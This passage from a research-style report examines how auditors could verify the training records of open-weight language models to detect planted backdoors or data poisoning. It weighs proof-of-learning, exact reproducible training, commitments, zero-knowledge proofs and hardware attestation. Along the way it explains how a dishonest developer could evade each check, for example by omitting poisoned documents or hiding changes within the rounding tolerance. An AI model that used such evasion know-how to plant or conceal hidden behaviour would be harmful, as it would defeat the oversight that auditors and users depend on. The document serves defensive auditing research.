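$$W_{\text{final}}-W_t=\sum_{k>t}\text{(change at step } k)$$

Subtracting the checkpoint at step $t$ from the final model cancels out anything the developer planted before that step. A very early checkpoint is more likely to be clean, but the difference then contains almost everything the model has learned. Subtracting the random starting weights isolates nothing, and even those weights may not be clean, since the 2022 backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues is hidden in random starting values. Checkpoints are most useful once somebody has recovered the trigger. If the backdoor stays in place after it first appears, an auditor with 1,000 checkpoints can repeatedly halve the interval and find the two checkpoints between which it appeared in about ten tests, then read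 the data the model saw between them. This assumes that the checkpoints come from the run that produced the model.

**The developer's own base model** is a good reference for anything planted in post-training, for instance by an employee who worked only on that stage. It doesn't help detect behavior planted in pretraining, where a few hundred documents can be enough. Honest post-training also changes far more of a model than Jane Street did. Kruger counted changes in only 485 of the second contest model's 90,427 weight tensors (blocks of numbers such as matrices). Teaching a base model to hold conversations, refuse requests and reason usually changes nearly all of its tensors, so a planted change would be mixed in with many others.

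**Another firm's model.** A competitor has no reason to share the developer's secret, but its weights are useless for subtraction. The matrices often have different shapes. Even two models that behave identically can store the same knowledge in a different order. If $B$ and $A$ are the matrices before and after a ReLU layer, and $P$ is any matrix that shuffles the layer's units, then

$$A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Bx)=(AP^{\top})\,\mathrm{ReLU}(PBx)$$

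Both sides give the same answer for every input, although the matrices look unrelated. A layer with 1,000 units has more than $10^{2{,}500}$ such arrangements, and nothing makes separate training runs arrive at the same one. An auditor can still compare what the two models do, as CrowdStrike did with R1 and Western models, but has to think of the right prompts first. The other firm's model may also have the behavior if it was trained on the suspect model's answers, as DeepSeek's smaller Llama-based model was on R1's, or if both firms collected the same doctored web pages.

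**A model retrained from the published recipe.** With a fully open release, outsiders could train their own reference model. For Olmo 3, the stages before post-training took as much as 1.2 million processor-hours, which would cost about $2.3 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The new model will learn the planted behavior too if the published recipe includes the planted material. If the developer left that material out, the new model won't have the behavior, and the two models will respond differently when the trigger appears.

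If the auditor retrains with different random numbers, however, the new model's weights will be arranged differently, so the auditor again has to compare behavior instead of subtracting one set of weights from the other. Pallakonda and colleagues had an easier case in *SilentCall* because their suspect model and its benign counterpart started from the same base model and followed the same recipe. An auditor who has the developer's random seed and data order can try to repeat the training run exactly. If the developer's record is accurate and the processors round every number the same way each time, the repeated run should produce the published weights.

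## Whether a published training record can be shown to be the true one

A developer that plants behavior in a fully open release can leave the evidence out of the published record. For example, it could train on a dataset that includes 250 planted documents, then delete them from the copy it releases. The rest of the record would be genuine, and auditors who read all of it would find nothing wrong.

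Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) formalized this substitution problem in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The developer trained the weights $W^*$ on the data $D^*$ but claims to have used different data, $D$. The auditor needs tests that an honest developer will very probably pass and a dishonest one will very probably fail. A false record can take two forms. The developer may have invented checkpoints that training on $D$ would never produce, or may have found a second dataset that really does lead to the same weights. In the second case, repeating the training would appear to confirm the false record.

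Most research on this problem concerns a customer who writes a training recipe, pays another company to follow it, and wants to know whether the company did. The original developer of an open model writes its own recipe, which makes the auditor's task harder. But a fully open release gives outsiders the data and checkpoints, so they don't need the elaborate methods researchers have devised to keep such material secret.

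### Ken Thompson's compiler

Compilers raise the same problem. A compiler turns human-readable source code into the binary file that a computer runs. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it also inserted the code for both behaviors into the new compiler. Thompson could then delete that code from the source. The source would look clean to anyone who read it, but compiling it with the existing binary would produce another backdoored compiler.

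Debian and other software projects now try to make their builds reproducible, meaning that compiling the same source always gives the same binary, bit for bit. They remove timestamps and other accidental differences so that several independent parties can compile the source and compare hashes. If the hashes differ, somebody used different source or a different tool, but matching hashes show only that the binary came from that source. In the xz case, an exact rebuild from the packaged files would have reproduced the backdoor.

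Reproducible builds also fail against Thompson's trick if everybody uses the same doctored compiler. David Wheeler proposed a remedy in 2005, which he called diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The result may look nothing like the suspect binary, because the two compilers choose different instructions, but it should behave as the source specifies.
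2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the second result with the suspect binary, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, it follows the same source as the compiler from the first step, so the two should produce identical output from identical input. If the files match, the suspect binary contains nothing that its source doesn't, provided that compilation is repeatable and the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same trick.

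A model's training data and code correspond to source code, and its weights correspond to the binary. Wheeler's method works because the second compilation removes the differences between two compilers, but training has no equivalent step. Two programs that train a model in slightly different ways produce different weights, and nothing later removes the difference. An auditor who wants an exact match therefore has to repeat the developer's own run, down to the rounding of individual numbers.

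### Retraining and rounding

Choi and colleagues point out that a government that routinely repeated every training run would need to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. But repeating the run for one important model may be affordable, since the estimate for Olmo 3 is about $2.3 million.

Rounding is the harder obstacle. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000, adds the other 0.4 and gets 1,000 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds up to 1,001.

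A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among thousands of small processing units, and different types of GPU divide it differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a calculation that comes to 0 on Nvidia's L40S and 0.0020 on its A100. Training feeds each result into the next step, so small differences grow.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software and random seed and switching on the available settings for repeatable results. Runs on the same type of GPU produced identical models, but runs on different types diverged increasingly as training continued. These models scored about the same overall but often disagreed on individual predictions.

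An auditor who repeats the training on different hardware will therefore get a model similar but not identical to the published one. The difference could come from rounding or from 250 documents missing from the record. The auditor has to tolerate some difference to avoid rejecting honest developers, and a dishonest developer can try to keep the effect of any omitted documents within that tolerance.

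### Re-running parts of the training

An auditor can reduce both the cost and the drift by repeating only short stretches. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already contained the outline of such a scheme, in which the auditor chooses afterwards which stretches to check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, gave it the name under which it became known. The trainer saves checkpoints during training and notes which data it used between them. The auditor loads the checkpoint from step $t$, repeats the next $k$ steps with the stated data, and accepts the stretch if the result $\hat W_{t+k}$ lies close enough to the recorded one:

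$$\|\hat W_{t+k}-W_{t+k}\|\le\delta$$

The tolerance $\delta$ has to be larger than the differences that rounding causes. It also has to be much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs, or the test would accept almost anything.

Jia and colleagues wanted to settle disputes about ownership and to check work done by hired computers. They imagined a thief who had somebody else's finished model and wanted to fake its training history without doing the training. They assumed that the thief used less computing power than the real trainer and didn't know the trainer's random numbers. Neither assumption holds for an original developer that lies about its own data.

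The scheme failed even against thieves. *“Adversarial Examples” for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) attacked it within months, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) followed. Choi and colleagues sort the known attacks into two kinds. An attacker can start from weights that look random but are already close to the final ones, or invent or rearrange training data so that each step moves the weights where it wants. The original rule for choosing which stretches to check was also weak. It sent the auditor to the largest changes in each pass through the data, so a cheat could do those stretches honestly and fake the rest.

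The most worrying result for planted behavior comes from *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), which shows that a trainer can sometimes replace the data points in its log with others that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. An auditor who repeats the step with the false data gets weights within the tolerance and accepts the false data as real. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) gives a general reason to distrust such tests. They reduce millions of weights to a single distance, and many different checkpoints can lie within the same distance.

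Choi and colleagues added tests that can be run on every stretch, because they need as little as 1.3% of the original run's computing power, plus some re-running of suspicious stretches. One test plots how far the weights moved between checkpoints, which should expose a sudden jump to a different model. Another relies on their finding that, in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, memorization of a training example is strongest just after the model trains on it and then fades. If the record places a document between the 40th and 41st checkpoints, the model's error on that document should therefore drop noticeably at the 41st.

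These tests are much better at exposing data the developer falsely listed than data it used but left out of the record. An auditor can look for signs that the model memorized a listed document, but can't run the test on a document nobody has mentioned. Liu and Sharma (2026) make this criticism in *Training Witnesses*, and found in their own experiments that the method doesn't reliably detect added data. Choi and colleagues consider it nearly certain that any efficient method will miss a record that differs from the truth in only a few data points. Omitting the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would be such a small difference, because they made up very little of the training text.

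Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, tried to make the tolerance harder to exploit. They compare gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights, and look at the whole spread of differences instead of one total. They set the limits by running honest training on ten GPUs. They also built an attack meant to change selected answers while staying within each method's limits. It got past proof-of-learning and the memorization tests in at least one setting each, but never past their own check. The method added 14.3% to the computation needed to fine-tune a Qwen3 model. It covers only cheating that is visible in the gradients and excludes attacks on the optimizer state, the running averages used in many training programs to calculate the next step.

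### What random checks catch

All these methods save money by checking only part of the run. Suppose that a record has 1,000 segments, that the developer falsified 10 of them, and that the auditor repeats 100 chosen at random. Even if repeating a false segment always exposes it, the chance of missing all ten is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{1000}\right)^{100}\approx 37\%$$

If the auditor never picks the same segment twice, the chance is about 35%. If only one segment is false, the auditor misses it about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, the auditor would need to repeat 950 of the 1,000 segments.

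Random checks therefore work well against a trainer that cheats often, for instance to save electricity, but badly against planted behavior, because the developer chooses where to put it. Large models commonly process millions of tokens in one training step, so all 250 documents would fit into a single segment, although they might not have the same effect there as when spread through training.

The same arithmetic applies to Liu and Sharma's results. Their system repeats 1% of the updates in a run, and they report that it almost always detects falsified data in the quantities that poisoning attacks need. In those tests, they spread the false data evenly through the run. A 1% check misses all of 500 false updates only 0.7% of the time, but it misses a single false update 99% of the time.

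A fully open release helps because auditors can share the work. If 50 groups each repeated 100 random segments, they would do five times the work of the original run, and the chance that all of them missed a particular segment would be about 0.5%. If they instead divided the segments among themselves, they could cover every segment with the work of one run, and each group would do only a small part of it.

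This requires the developer to save far more than most do. Each segment needs a checkpoint at its start, with the optimizer state as well as the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, one copy of the weights takes about 810 gigabytes, so a thousand copies would take about 810 terabytes before adding any optimizer state.

### Commitments before and during the run

A developer could rewrite its training record after auditors announce which segments they will check. To guard against this, the developer publishes a hash of the record, called a commitment, before the announcement. If the developer later changes the record, it will no longer match the hash.

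For large records, developers can use a Merkle tree. They hash every document, then hash the hashes in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains, called the root. Anyone who has the root can use a short chain of hashes to check that a document belongs to the dataset. With 155 million documents, the chain has 28 links.

In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer publishes a root for its checkpoints at the end of each pass through the data. A random number generated afterward, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain, determines which segments the auditor will repeat. Because the trainer can't predict the choice, it can't limit its falsifications to segments that won't be repeated. The trainer can delete the checkpoints that weren't chosen, which saves storage but prevents anyone from examining them later with better tools.

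A commitment fixes what the developer claims and when, but it doesn't make the claim true. If the developer commits to a dataset that includes the planted documents, it can no longer delete them unnoticed. If it commits to a clean dataset and trains on another, the hash will still match the clean dataset, and only repeating the training can reveal the difference.

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes one way a developer could get around an incomplete commitment, which is to train on private data first and then continue on the declared data. Every segment of the declared training would be genuine, but the starting weights would already contain whatever the model had learned from the private data. The commitment therefore has to cover the starting weights, and auditors have to confirm that these are fresh random numbers.

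*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes that the developer commit to the data, the starting weights and the architecture before training begins, then publish hashes of intermediate results at every step. The paper notes that a developer could still produce consistent hashes for a computation that never took place. To rule that out, it proposes that auditors attach their own recording devices to the network cables between the developer's machines and compare the recorded traffic with the published hashes. The traffic has to be recorded during training, so outsiders could not add this evidence after a model's release.

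### Exact repetition on different hardware

The tolerance would be unnecessary if two machines could be made to produce exactly the same digits. Srivastava and colleagues achieved this for small models. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with more digits than the finished model needs and round after each operation, which nearly always gives them the same number. Occasionally a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that one machine rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices where necessary.

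The auditor needed only 20 to 25 such corrections per training step. With the log, three types of GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million weights, trained from scratch, and for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for GPT-2 took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights.

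Exact agreement also makes disputes easy to settle. If the auditor's final hash differs from the developer's, the two can compare checkpoints, repeatedly halving the run, until they find the first interval on which they disagree. A judge can then repeat only that interval to see who is lying. One honest auditor is enough to expose a false record, even if all the others are corrupt.

The trainer still has a little freedom, because it could record false choices in the rounding log and the auditor would copy some of them. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, since the trainer still has to use the agreed data and settings, but they leave the full analysis to later work. They also hadn't adapted the method to training across many machines, which all large models need.

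Other researchers accept that the auditor must use the same type of hardware as the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report exact repetition for a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100 processors, with an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%. Larger runs often split individual layers between processors. In those runs, current methods of forcing repeatable results reduce the communication speed between processors by 64% to 89%, and the faster method they propose hasn't been built yet. The work so far suggests that a developer could make its run repeatable if it planned to from the start. A dishonest developer can plausibly claim that nobody could reproduce its weights exactly, because this is true for honest developers that didn't plan for it.

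### Mathematical proofs of training

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check a training run without repeating it. The proof shows that the calculation followed its stated rules and reveals nothing else about it. The prover turns every operation into an equation and produces a short proof that all the equations hold. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) explain in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* that existing proofs of training cover the whole process, from the data and the random seed to the final model.

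An open release doesn't need the secrecy such a proof provides, but it could benefit from the fact that anyone can check the proof in seconds on ordinary equipment. A bank wouldn't need a supercomputer or a trusted laboratory. Because the proof covers every step, a developer can't hide a false segment among accurate ones.

The difficulty is producing the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews the existing systems. The largest proofs of real training steps cover models with 3 to 13 billion weights, and only for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition. Proving one step takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. If the same ratio applied to the 47 days of Olmo 3's training before post-training, the proof would take about 129 years on the same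 equipment. The ratio is likely to be higher for full training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times the original computation, which would turn 47 days into about 64,000 years.

Current proof systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one that produced the published weights. Their mathematics requires exact arithmetic, so they replace the decimals that GPUs use with whole numbers.

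The title of *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a "proof of training", but the method proves only how well the finished model performs, which avoids the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to its weights, the auditor chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the committed model does on them. This takes about two minutes for the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights. The method adds nothing for an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model and run the test.

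Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs comes from today's systems rather than the idea itself. They would prove only randomly chosen calculations from a fully committed run, and estimate that a working version is about 36 months away and would add 2% to 10% overhead for the developer. Nobody has built it. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, where a developer could plant a rule through the reward, or the mixture-of-experts architecture, which DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use. Because it would prove only a sample, it could also miss a small number of false calculations. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice in case they mature.

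### Trusting the chip instead

Some processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in a sealed area and sign a statement about what they ran, a process called hardware attestation. If the statement covers the data, the code and the resulting weights, an auditor only has to check the signature. Xia and colleagues describe the approach as fast but dependent on trust in the chip's maker and in the software that seals the area.

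Such a scheme is especially hard to rely on when the suspect is the original developer, which usually owns the machines or controls access to them. It has the time, physical access and skilled engineers to tamper with them. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all the guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Su and colleagues cite recent attacks on AI programs inside sealed areas. A handful of companies make these chips, and a government may also not trust a supplier from a rival country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification are six to ten years away.

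Liu and Sharma replace the special chip with software. A small program runs next to the training, records each update in a signed chain, and repeats 1% of the updates. They tested it on models with up to 2.02 billion weights, where it made training at most 19% slower. The program is deliberately hard to read, and the scheme depends on the trainer being unable to alter or imitate it, which Liu and Sharma call an engineering assumption. That assumption may be reasonable for a leaderboard that compares academic models, but a large developer with a strong motive would have the program on its own computers for months.

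| Method | Largest published test in these studies | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests (Choi and colleagues) | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% of the training run |
| Exact repetition on different GPUs (Srivastava and colleagues) | 117 million weights, fine-tuning | 20% to 40% more time for the trainer |
| Exact repetition on the same type of GPU (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 7 billion weights | 1.6% to 8.2% |
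| Signed log with 1% of updates repeated (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion weights | Up to 19% more time |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a training step (Xia and colleagues' review) | 13 billion weights, LoRA only | About 1,000 times the step |

DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, is about 50 times as large as the largest model in the table.

### Who chooses the random numbers

The 2022 backdoor for random Fourier features showed that a developer can follow its training recipe exactly and still cheat by tampering with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore argue that any proof of correct training must also cover the randomness, and they list three ways to do this. The auditor can supply the random numbers, the developer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can produce them jointly by a coin-flipping protocol, which works as long as at least one server is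 honest.

In a simple version of coin-flipping, each participant secretly picks a large random number $r_i$ and publishes its hash. When all the hashes are public, everyone reveals their numbers, and the seed is

$$s=(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_n)\bmod 2^{256}$$

A participant can't change their number after seeing the others, because it would no longer match its hash. If even one participant chose at random, the sum is random. The protocol also needs a rule for a participant who dislikes the result and refuses to reveal their number.

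The order of the data needs the same protection, because researchers have shown that order alone can influence what a model learns, even when the data is unaltered. The developer can't choose the order if the agreed seed determines it. Choi and colleagues make a fixed data order part of their defense against false records.

The developer has to commit to its data and code before the seed is drawn, or it could adapt them to the seed. Committing to a seed that it picked itself isn't enough, since it may have tried thousands before choosing one. The developer could also start several runs with properly drawn seeds and publish only the result it prefers, unless the public record shows the abandoned runs.

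Having an outsider choose the random seed takes almost no resources, whereas every other protection in this field takes a lot, so there is little reason to let the developer choose it. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that the wider approach of verifying training suits a customer who knows exactly what training to order and only rents the computers, but is much harder to apply when the trainer also supplies the expertise. The original developer of an open-weight model supplies all of that expertise.

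### Following a harmful recipe

If every check succeeds, and auditors who repeat the whole run with an outside seed get the published weights bit for bit, they know that the stated data and code produced the model. But if the data contains examples that plant a behavior, the repeated run plants that behavior too.

Even after verifying the training record, an auditor still has to read it, and it may contain planted material that looks harmless. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to be able to prove that every document passed an agreed filter. This would show that the filter ran, but the filter would still miss anything it was not built to recognize.

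The auditor also needs a verified record for every model that wrote training text or scored answers, and those records may list further models that need verified records too. Thompson's compiler had a similar problem, because its source was clean but the older binary that compiled it inserted a backdoor.

If the published record is true, any planted examples are in the public files, and the developer can't deny using them. But somebody still has to find them. A compiler whose source code openly contained a backdoor would pass Wheeler's test, but a programmer could find the backdoor by reading the source. For a large language model, the source includes trillions of tokens of text, far more than a person could read.
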